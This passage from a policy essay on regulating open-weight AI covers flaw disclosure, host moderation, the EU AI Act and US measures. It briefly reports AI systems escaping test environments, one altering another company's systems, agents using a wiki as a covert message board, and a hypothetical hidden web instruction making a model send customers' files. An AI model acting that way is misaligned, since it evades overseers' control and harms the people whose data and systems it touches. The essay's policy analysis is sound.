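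Open models also make it harder to identify which model was involved in an incident. The hospital may know that an intruder used AI without knowing which model. A business that runs an open model for customers knows which one it is running, so it should record the file hash of that version, any changes it made, and the tools the model could access. Investigators can do little with a description like "a Llama model", because there are tens of thousands of modified versions.

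Workshop participants said that companies also had little incentive to report incidents and that much of the relevant information was proprietary. Some laws now set deadlines for reporting the most serious incidents, but voluntary reporting would still matter for less serious ones. It would help if a company could report a near miss to a neutral body that removed the company's name before sharing the lesson.

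### Reporting flaws

A flaw can be worth reporting before it has harmed anyone. Workshop participants were unsure where to send such reports, and in particular whether to report a model's bad behaviour through the same channel as an ordinary security hole. They also asked who could act after a problem was found. For an open model, this includes the developer, the host, and everyone who adapts or deploys a copy.

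Drupal's practice of keeping a flaw confidential until a fix is ready suits open-weight models less well. The sensible way to handle a flaw in these models depends on who could use the information.

Suppose a researcher finds that a hidden instruction on a web page can make Heron send a customer's files to a stranger. A deployer can prevent this by removing the model's permission to send files, even if the laboratory never produces a better version. The researcher should tell the laboratory and the main deployers at once, and the public soon afterwards, because silence would leave every copy exposed. Some copies will stay exposed anyway because their owners never read the warning.

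Suppose the researcher discovers an inexpensive way to restore knowledge about biological weapons that the laboratory had filtered out. Publishing the method would help attackers and almost no one else. The public still needs to know that the filtering failed, because other developers may be relying on the same filtering technique and the laboratory has to answer for its decision to release the weights.

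Keeping the method secret has drawbacks too. Other people may rediscover it, and a developer could exaggerate the danger to hide an embarrassing mistake. Someone outside the company should therefore decide what to withhold and reconsider the decision at fixed intervals.

### What hosts can do

After an open model is published, its host has more practical power over it than anyone else. The host can remove a model or account, block downloads, hide a listing from searches, or require users to log in and identify themselves. It can also switch off the tools that let visitors try a model in the browser or start it on a rented server. Tse and colleagues regard hosts and deployers as the main remaining points of control and name Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope as places where oversight happens.

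*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) traces how Hugging Face's rules developed. The company's first terms of service, in 2021, contained little except a right to remove anything that concerned the company. By August 2023, Hugging Face had a long list of restricted content, including sexual content made without the consent of the people it shows, all sexual content involving minors, and code designed to break into computers. When staff assess a model, they consider its origin, how its developers handle it and how people have used it.

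ModelScope, which Alibaba runs, is the main Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face. Chinese law requires online platforms to remove prohibited material that users post and report it to the authorities. This duty to police uploads is broader than the one Hugging Face has under American law, but it also covers political speech that the government dislikes. Gorwa and Veale studied Hugging Face, GitHub and the image-model site Civitai, so their findings may not apply to ModelScope. A model that one host removes may remain available on the other.

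Hugging Face's first big test came in 2022, when Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber, uploaded a model called GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned an open model on more than 130 million posts from an extremist message board, then let it post there over 30,000 times. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, at first suggested leaving it up with clearer warnings and without the one-click tools. Staff later blocked access completely because they could not find a mechanism that would "ensure others use the model exclusively for research purposes". Kilcher was able to defend his project in the public discussion on the model's page.

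Hugging Face has since removed a model far more capable than GPT-4chan. In early October 2026, it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose maker advertised it for offensive cyber operations, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. In November, the same uploader still had other models on the site that were described as unrestricted, including another GLM-5.3 derivative that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A different account offered a version that its maker said had passed tests at writing ransomware and keyloggers.

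Hugging Face seems to have acted more on how the uploader advertised the model than on what it could do. That is understandable, since the company's policy is partly about purpose and a description is much easier to check than a capability. But the uploader could presumably have kept the removed version online by describing it as a security testing tool.

### How much a host can check

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. That is well under 1% of the models on the site. Reviewing each one for half an hour would take about 3,250 hours, or roughly a year's work for two people. A company of Hugging Face's size could manage that, though half an hour is only enough time to look at the description and run a few simple tests.

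It is hard to decide what to do about models whose safeguards have been removed. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created a popular tool for removing them, told reporters that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. He has an obvious interest in saying so. But the computer security expert Alan Woodward, who thinks distributing such models is plainly risky, agrees that they help professionals look for weaknesses. Catherine Flick, a professor of technology ethics, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks.

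If the host removed every model with one of these tags, people would also learn to stop using the tags, and the host would lose its easiest way of finding the models. It would probably do better to require honest labels, leave weak models alone, and restrict access to altered versions of the most capable ones. Uploaders who hid that they had removed safeguards would then face a harsher penalty than those who declared it.

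Gorwa and Veale note that hosts do not verify the contact details people give for a gated download, and suggest that the practice could amount to "friction theatre". Meta supplied its own list of approved email addresses when it released Llama 2 through Hugging Face. Such a list restricts access more than a box to click, but few small developers have the staff to approve people one by one.

Images may need stricter treatment than text. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that a European watchdog tested nine leading image tools on Hugging Face and found that seven would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. It is hard to think of a defensive use that would require offering this ability to everyone. The result is also evidence that a written ban achieves little unless somebody tests the models.

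Gorwa and Veale suggest that hosts scan descriptions for warning signs, employ people to search for dangerous models and give complainants a standard "evidence pack" to fill in. A pack for Heron-Free might contain the file hash, the prompts tried, the model's replies and any proof of real fraud. In 2023 they saw little evidence that anyone could automate a serious assessment of a model. Today's AI agents could probably run a standard set of tests on many uploads, but a person would still have to judge whether a tool for finding security holes was mainly for attack or defence.

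Removal also pushes some models to places that nobody moderates. In 2019, GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, a program that altered photographs of women to make them appear nude, but Gorwa and Veale found several still on the site four years later. Civitai sells private storage that lets customers keep access to a model after the site deletes it. In 2023, a service called Shoggoth offered to share models directly between users' computers so that no company could remove them. Strict moderation can still keep casual users away from a harmful model, but it may prevent investigators from observing the people most determined to use it.

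### Private companies as regulators

Relying on hosts in this way lets a few companies decide what software the public may share, though nobody elected them, no judge is involved and users often have no right of appeal. In August 2023, Hugging Face removed a model that apparently let people make the Chinese leader Xi Jinping sing whatever they liked. Staff cited a ban on "religious and political activities", which an obscure developer had written into the licence of software used to build the model. Many countries would protect such a model as satire.

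Hugging Face initially concealed who had asked for the removal. After journalists reported the case, the company said the request had come from the rightsholder. Gorwa and Veale could not determine whether official pressure was behind it. GitHub had received a similar request from China in 2021, based on Chinese law, and apparently refused to remove the tools worldwide.

Stokel-Walker argues that Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face makes the platform's handling of unguarded models a more pressing issue. Nvidia could gain from lenient rules in general because it sells the chips that run open models, and from strict rules for competitors because it publishes models of its own.

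The alternatives are not obviously better. A host that removed nothing would distribute tools for abuse, and a government that reviewed every upload would have even more power over speech. Any host has to decide what to list, so the practical question is how to limit that power. A host could act alone in clear cases, such as models built to make images of child abuse, and refer disputed ones to an outside panel. It should give reasons, allow appeals and publish every removal request, naming any government behind it. Gorwa and Veale would also stop hosts from enforcing whatever terms a licence contains, and have them recognise at most an approved list of licences.

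### A disclosure scheme

All these mechanisms depend on information reaching someone who can use it. Publishing everything would tell attackers too much, but reporting only to a regulator would leave nobody able to check whether the regulator was doing its job. The following scheme would suit the developer of a highly capable open model. The suggested deadlines run from the day the developer learns of a problem, unless the table gives another date.

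| Information | Public | Vetted researchers | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash, parent models and changes | On release | On release | On release |
| Safety tests | Scores with and without safeguards, on release | Methods, on release | Full results and internal objections, before release |
| Use of the developer's own service | Totals every three months | Anonymised patterns of abuse every three months | The same, with individual records only by legal order |
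| Serious incident | Summary within 30 days | Technical details within 14 days | First notice within 3 days |
| Flaw that deployers can guard against | Warning and precautions within 14 days | Details within 3 days | Details within 3 days |
| Flaw that mainly helps attackers | Its existence and seriousness within 30 days | The method, under secure conditions | The method within 3 days |

An independent body, such as a research council, should choose the vetted researchers, since a developer would be tempted to pick friendly ones. The researchers should include people from countries that use the model but did not build it. Hosts and large deployers would follow the same timetable for incidents and flaws they discover, because they will often know about them before the developer does.

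The last row applies, for example, to the method for restoring Heron's knowledge of biological weapons. The researcher reports it to the laboratory, which tells the regulator within three days. Two vetted teams then try to reproduce it on secure computers. If they succeed, the laboratory announces within the month that its filtering can be undone cheaply, and gives a rough cost but no instructions. The host searches for derivatives that show signs of the method and restricts them. Every six months, the regulator asks the vetted teams whether secrecy still serves a purpose, and publishes its answer.

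### Who checks that the disclosures are true

A developer has good reason to choose tests that flatter its model. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that lying becomes harder when the safety card has to agree with the use policy and the licence. This seems a weak safeguard, because a company can easily write three documents that are consistent but misleading. Their other suggestion, outside audits, is more convincing.

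Outsiders can repeat the refusal tests on the published weights, so an official auditor should spend most of its time on what outsiders cannot check, such as claims about the training data, private tests or staff objections.

The auditor can check a random sample of claims. Suppose a developer makes 50 claims that only an auditor can verify, and five are false. If the auditor checks ten at random, it has about a 69% chance of finding at least one false claim. Finding one could trigger a full audit at the developer's expense, and the host could mark the safety card as unreliable until that audit is finished.

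Regulators also need oversight, because one that did nothing about a serious warning might prefer that nobody found out. Regulators could publish the number and type of reports they receive and how long they take to respond, while a court or parliamentary committee inspects the secret reports.

### Privacy, trade secrets and dangerous details

The case for disclosure is weakest where it would expose ordinary users. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. Rao and colleagues point out that companies often cannot legally share activity logs without consent, and that even timestamps and details of what an AI agent did could help identify its user. Grouping the data protects people but can hide the unusual cases that investigators most need. The scheme therefore gives researchers only anonymised patterns and requires a legal order for individual records. It should never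 be used to justify making people's private copies report back to the developer. That would remove one of the main benefits of open models and would not stop anyone able to disable the reporting.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding information once a developer has published its weights, because it can no longer claim that the model itself is secret. It may still want to protect its training data and methods, and companies also fear that describing their data will invite lawsuits. But an auditor can examine this material confidentially, without revealing it to competitors. The results of safety tests are hardly trade secrets, even when they are embarrassing.

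The hardest of these conflicts arises when publicising a flaw is dangerous because nobody can repair it in every copy, and the danger would grow with the model's abilities. Publishing the full details of an easy way to make a model write insulting jokes does little harm and helps other researchers, but if a method helps someone start an epidemic, even announcing that it exists might encourage people to look for it. The regulator should then be able to delay the announcement beyond 30 days, although this protects the public only until somebody else finds the method. As a condition of the delay, the regulator should have to tell other developers who rely on the same safeguard and record its reasons for later review.

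## Supervising developers by law

Disclosure deadlines have little effect unless a regulator can demand the information and punish developers that withhold it. The European Union has had such a regulator since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models (those that can do many different tasks). California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws, and the US federal government relies mostly on voluntary promises.

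### Who counts as a provider in the EU

The AI Act puts its duties on a model's provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and makes it available in the EU under their own name. It applies whether the model is free or paid, and wherever the provider is based. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets and will enforce these rules, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

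As a rough test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes about that many operations. The rules therefore cover models nearly three thousand times smaller than Kimi K3.

Whoever uploads a new model to a public repository, not the repository's host, has placed it on the market and is its provider. When a consortium has a model built, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator. Under these rules, even a project without a legal entity would probably have a provider with legal duties. For BigScience, that would likely have been Hugging Face.

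A foreign developer can avoid becoming a provider by clearly excluding the EU from the distribution and use of its model. If another business then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that business becomes the provider. It would have to answer for a model it did not train, perhaps with little help from the developer.

### What open release removes

Providers of open models can be exempt from three of the Act's duties, but only if the model does not pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

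| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Exempt | Required |
| Give documentation to businesses that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Required | Required |
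| Publish a summary of the training content | Required | Required |
| Test for systemic risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Does not apply | Required |

The Commission reasons that a provider has already been fairly transparent if it publishes a model's weights, architecture and instructions. The two duties about training content still apply because the weights reveal little about the data used to train the model.

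This reasoning does not really justify the third exemption. A representative gives regulators somebody inside the EU to question, which publishing the weights does not do. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so the exemption matters in practice for their smaller models.

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the weights together with information about the model's architecture and use, including its capabilities and limitations. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and share the model. The provider also may not make money from access to the model, and the Commission interprets this condition broadly. A provider would lose the exemption by charging companies for a model that academics get free, by offering the model only on a website that carries paid advertisements, or by collecting personal data for anything except security. It could still sell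 optional support or extra features.

Providers may verify users' identities before a download without losing the exemption, as long as they do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

### Licences that restrict use

The Commission's position on use restrictions is less clear. One paragraph of the guidelines calls for licences that allow use "without any restrictions", apart from conditions such as crediting the developer or sharing derivatives on similar terms. A later paragraph permits "specific, safety-oriented terms" that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria that do not unfairly target particular users.

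The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), concludes that licences may contain these safety terms. That seems the better reading, because the later paragraph would otherwise have no purpose.

A clause against developing biological weapons would therefore probably be acceptable. A licence limited to research or non-commercial use would not qualify for the exemption. Neither would one that requires companies with more than a certain number of users to sign a separate agreement, such as Meta's licence for Llama 4, which sets the threshold at 700 million monthly users. The bans on building competing models that Klyman found in many use policies have no obvious safety purpose, so a provider that imposed one would probably lose the exemption too. Alibaba's ban on explicit content would be harder to judge if it were part of the licence for Qwen.

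EU law allows more restrictions on use than the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source does, and it requires less information about training data. A model could therefore qualify for the EU's open-source exemption without meeting that definition.

This gives developers a modest reason to write short, specific use policies, since they might lose the exemption if they list many prohibitions. The incentive is modest because a provider that loses the exemption only has to write the documentation and, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative. Providers of the most capable models have these duties whatever their licence says.

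### Where the exemption ends

A model has systemic risk under the Act if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations meets the first condition.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk because it is based on transparency, which does not prevent this kind of harm. Under the Act, systemic risk means significant effects on areas such as public health, security or fundamental rights that can spread widely through the businesses and products that use a model. For example, a model that helps criminals attack hospitals would still help them even if researchers could inspect all its weights.

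Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by testing how they respond to hostile users. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers it runs on. Some of these duties fit open models poorly. Once the weights are public, security against theft matters little, and the developer cannot fully meet the duty to reduce risks throughout the model's life.

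The Commission's definition of a model suits open releases better because everything a provider develops from one large initial training run counts as the same model. The Commission would presumably regard GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which share a base, as stages of one model. If that model had systemic risk, Z.ai would have to update its assessment to cover the further training that produced GLM-5.3.

A provider can dispute the classification, but the Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a model safe enough to escape it. This is sensible when anyone can remove the safeguards. However, a provider may argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, and the Commission expects that standard to rise over time. The developer of an open model that trails the best closed models by several months could therefore claim that the model does not belong in the category,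 even if it is much more dangerous than anything available when the Act passed. The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai has the same weakness.

The Commission could respond by designating the model, but it would then have to build the case itself instead of requiring the provider to supply evidence against the presumption.

### When an adapter becomes a provider

Under the Commission's rough test, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used in the original training. A company that used 4×10²⁴ operations to adapt a model trained with 3×10²⁵ would not ordinarily become a provider, because it used only about 13% of the original amount.

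Suppose instead that the developer never disclosed the original figure and the company cannot estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, the Commission then sets the cutoff at a third of the 10²⁵ threshold, or about 3.3×10²⁴. The company has done the same work but is now above the cutoff. It would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties of a systemic-risk provider, although its documentation would need to cover only the modification.

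The fallback is stricter for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, because a third of 10²⁵ is less than a third of the operations used to train them. If the developer of such a model keeps the figure secret, those who adapt the model are therefore more likely to have legal duties. They have good reason to ask for the figure, or at least to try to estimate it from the model's size and the amount of training data.

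Small differences in an estimate can also decide the matter, because the guidelines allow an error of 30% either way. If the company honestly estimated its true figure of 4×10²⁴ operations as 3.2×10²⁴, the estimate would be within the permitted error but below the fallback threshold.

Fine-tuning that weakens safeguards takes far less computation than either threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the data. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on ten million tokens would therefore take about 6×10¹⁸ operations. The fallback threshold is more than 500,000 times higher, and the ordinary threshold in this example is over 1.6 million times higher.

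In *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the law firm WilmerHale thinks the rule is particularly relevant to companies that adapt models for fields such as health, finance and marketing. Few of these companies are likely to meet the rule's criterion soon. The Commission accepts that few current modifications meet it, and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

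Computing power, though, is only an indication of whether the adapter has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Stripping the safeguards from a very capable model could plausibly change its systemic risk, so the European Commission could argue that someone who did this became a provider, even if the modification took little computing power. This is unlikely, because the Commission explains in its questions and answers about the guidelines that adapters become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and specifies the one-third test. The Act's definition also covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which may leave out an anonymous hobbyist.

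The guidelines may do more to make the original developer responsible for small modifications. The Commission treats those who make large modifications as providers partly because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such changes will affect the risk. This suggests that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller changes, especially one as common as removing refusals. On that reading, a developer whose model had systemic risk could not comply by testing it only with the refusals intact, as the laboratory did with Heron.

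If Heron did not have systemic risk and qualified for the exemption, its laboratory would need only a copyright policy and a training summary. The Act's rules for general-purpose models would not require it to test the refusals. That is reasonable for a weak model, but it depends on 10²⁵ operations being a good guide to which models are dangerous. Better training methods allow developers to get more ability from the same computing power. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a larger one without having to count the computing power used to train the larger model. The Commission can change the threshold, and would probably have to do so repeatedly as models trained with less computing power improved.

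### The Commission's powers

The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes powers that the Office can use in stages. It can demand documents and other information. If the answers are insufficient, or independent experts warn of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and ask for access to it, including the source code. It can then require the provider to obey the rules, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

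The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 3% would exceed €9 billion. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up could be fined far more than it earned from a free model. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

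The AI Office can evaluate an open model without asking for access, but it would need the developer's cooperation to see anything the developer has not published.

Before ordering measures, the Commission can open what the Act calls a structured dialogue. If the provider offers commitments that deal with the problem, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which companies often promise to change their behaviour without any finding that they broke the rules. An open-weight developer can do little about a model it has already released, so its most useful commitments would probably concern its next one. It might promise to let outsiders test that model before it publishes the weights.

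Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Providers that do not follow the code must demonstrate compliance in another way, and the Commission has warned that they may receive more requests for information.

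### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, and some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security.

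Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, did not say which companies were involved. She told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. An open-weight developer could usefully answer the question about evaluators, but it would have much less to say about theft or monitoring once the weights were public.

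The enforcement made public since then mostly concerns closed models. In early September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. By then, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their recent incidents, including how they had changed their safety practices. These cases are a reasonable priority but weak evidence of how the Commission would handle a dangerous open model.

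The AI Office is small for the job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit's staff at 36. A Commission official gave Soares slightly different figures, with 34 people in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team, out of 145 in the whole office. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the 2027 budget. A report by the policy group Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

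Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Given how few staff the Office has, this is surely right. But it means the Office will rarely look at the roughly two million models on Hugging Face, so hosts will remain the main check on derivatives.

Several campaign groups warn in an open letter, which Uuk summarises, that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to develop the ability to verify claims about computing power and test results. Publishing a model's weights helps only partly, because outsiders can count the parameters but cannot tell from the count how much data the developer used. They need both numbers to estimate whether training crossed 10²⁵ operations.

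The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), employees can report violations securely, and businesses that build on a model can report its provider. A general complaint tool covers the AI systems the Office supervises. A hospital attacked with a private copy of an open model would not clearly qualify to use any of these channels, even though it has suffered the harm the rules should prevent.

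Early enforcement can have an effect without fines. Christoph notes that the Commission opened cases against large online platforms within months of gaining similar powers over them. It issued no fines in those cases during the first year, but the companies still took compliance more seriously. Whether AI developers will do the same may depend partly on politics. Soares reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law.

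### What a recall can achieve

A recall would have some effect on an open model. The provider could take the weights off its page, ask hosts to remove official copies, shut down any service it ran and warn the deployers it knew about. Many European businesses would probably stop using the model to avoid having to explain to customers or insurers why they had kept a recalled product. Since the largest models need expensive hardware, this could noticeably reduce their use.

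The Commission's order would not delete private copies, because the Commission would direct it at the provider, and most people who hold copies are not providers. Derivatives that other people had uploaded would stay online unless the hosts removed them or another law required their removal.

A badly designed recall could make the remaining copies more dangerous. If the provider deleted its documentation and stopped publishing warnings, people who kept using the model would not hear about new flaws. The Commission should therefore require the provider to keep safety information online and keep telling deployers about serious problems.

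The notification rule may be more useful for open models than the power of recall. A provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will exceed 10²⁵ operations. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. The AI Office could then have months to ask questions while the weights are still only on the developer's servers.

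However, the Act does not require providers to wait for approval before they publish, and the Commission's powers to restrict, withdraw and recall models seem better suited to those already on the market. For an open AGI, the months before release would be the best opportunity to prevent serious harm. The Office would need enough staff to evaluate the model in that time and a clear legal basis for stopping its release.

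### State laws in America

American states demand less of developers than the EU does. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

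New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at about the same time. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

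The audits could be the most valuable of these requirements, because a published framework does not show whether the company follows it. But an annual audit could easily miss the most important decision about an open model, whether to publish its weights, because a developer might train and release the model between audits.

The fines are small. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue, while fines in the EU can reach 3%. Bad publicity and pressure from investors may do more to make large companies comply.

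California's SB 53 applies even to developers who publish their weights, because it counts making a model available for copying or modification as deploying it. The New York and Illinois laws also appear to cover developers based on their size and the kind of model they build, regardless of how they release it. SB 53 does not limit its duties to American companies, so in principle it could apply to Alibaba or Moonshot if one of their models crossed the threshold. New York and Illinois would have a similar interest in foreign models that people use there. But any state would have difficulty collecting a fine from a company with no staff or property in the United States.

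The revenue threshold leaves a more serious gap. A start-up could train a model as capable as those of the largest companies and give it away without earning $500 million. In California it would still have to report incidents but would not need to publish a safety framework. The EU avoids this problem by basing its test on computing power and capability instead of income.

### The White House accord

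The federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" here refers to AI in general. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use the term that way.

Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have to start work before those standards are settled.

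Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have published open-weight models, and their auditors could in principle examine how the companies decide to release them. The six companies do not include Amazon, which made the best American open model in Raschka's December comparison, or any of the Chinese developers that lead the field. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that missed a deadline would mainly risk embarrassment and a worse relationship with the administration.

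### Whether open models should face the same review

The administration also has a voluntary programme for reviewing advanced models before release. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, writes that the programme apparently leaves out open-weight models. He attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which feared export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. He agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks they should face the same review as closed ones.

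MacCarthy's main argument is that open-weight and closed models can cause the same harm. During a security test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta was then planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less thoroughly just because Meta has made a different business decision about its release. He adds that the open-weight Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

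One objection is that reviewing an open model is pointless because people can remove its safeguards, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy mentions a researcher who asked a Chinese open model without safeguards how to make poliovirus for a pandemic, and got an answer. He replies that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning it or by training another model on its answers, though its developer can suspend the accounts involved. A better reply is that reviewers can modify the open model as an attacker would and then test it, instead of relying on tests of whether it refuses harmful requests.

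Another objection is that a review has to be able to stop a dangerous release, but nobody can enforce a ban on weights that are already public. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the files anyway. MacCarthy answers that most people get models from hosts such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and that American law can reach those companies. He compares a ban to gun control, which can improve public safety even though some criminals still get guns. His answer is persuasive for ordinary users and very large models, but less so for a small model that a determined attacker already has on their own computer. This problem does not arise when a reviewer sees the model before publication.

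Supporters of an exemption have a stronger argument about costs. A long review might be a minor expense for Meta but a serious one for a university or a start-up, and reviewing only American models would help Chinese competitors. MacCarthy would address foreign competition by requiring a review of any model sold in the United States, which he thinks would also give Washington more leverage in safety talks with Beijing. Small developers would still face the expense, but a threshold based on capability would help them because most small models would never need a review.

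Equal review is therefore a good principle if it means holding equally capable models to the same safety standard, but the tests should differ. Reviewers of a closed model can give some credit for its filters and monitoring, and check them again after release. Reviewers of an open model should ignore any safeguard that a user can remove, and finish the difficult tests before the developer publishes the weights. Developers of open models would sometimes have to wait longer to release them, which is a real disadvantage.

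Exempting open models from review would also give companies an incentive to publish the weights of any model they expected to fail it. This incentive would grow as models became more dangerous.

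## Restricting release or distribution by government order

A review protects the public only if officials can act on a bad result. The government could order the developer not to publish the weights, hosts not to distribute them, chip and cloud companies not to supply computing power, or businesses not to use the model.

| Who receives the order | What it can stop | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, before publication | The release itself, while only the developer has the weights | Stolen weights, and similar models from other countries |
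| Hosts | Easy downloads, and so most casual use | Existing copies, foreign hosts and direct sharing |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | Large training runs, and large-scale use of the biggest models | Smuggled or home-made chips, and small models on ordinary computers |
| Businesses that use the model | Official and commercial reliance on it | Criminals, private users and everyone abroad |

China already requires every AI service open to its public to pass a security assessment and register with the national internet regulator before launch, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. More than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025, which they take as evidence that such reviews are compatible with fast development. But the system also enforces political censorship, and the requirement applies to launching a service, which differs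 from publishing weights.

The newest American measure applies to computing power. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China and Russia to identify their end users. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) adds that sellers will face extra licensing requirements for chips going to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. The aim is to stop Chinese developers from renting chips they are barred from buying. The rule could slow the training of Moonshot's next model, but it does not affect the weights Moonshot has already published.

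Congress has concentrated on restricting who uses the models. In December 2025, it ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Sharma (2026) observes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through the government's own purchasing. Such rules are easy to enforce because the government is the customer. They can protect an agency from hidden flaws in a model, but they do not stop someone else from using the same model to attack a hospital.

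### How export controls treat published weights

Export controls restrict which foreigners may receive sensitive technology. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added some model weights to the list of controlled items. The new entry, 4E091, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in California's SB 53.

The entry exempted any model whose weights had been "published". The LessWrong post *The Open-Weight Paradox* (not the paper of the same name) explains that American export law treats technology as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. The post takes this to mean that every open-weight model is automatically exempt.

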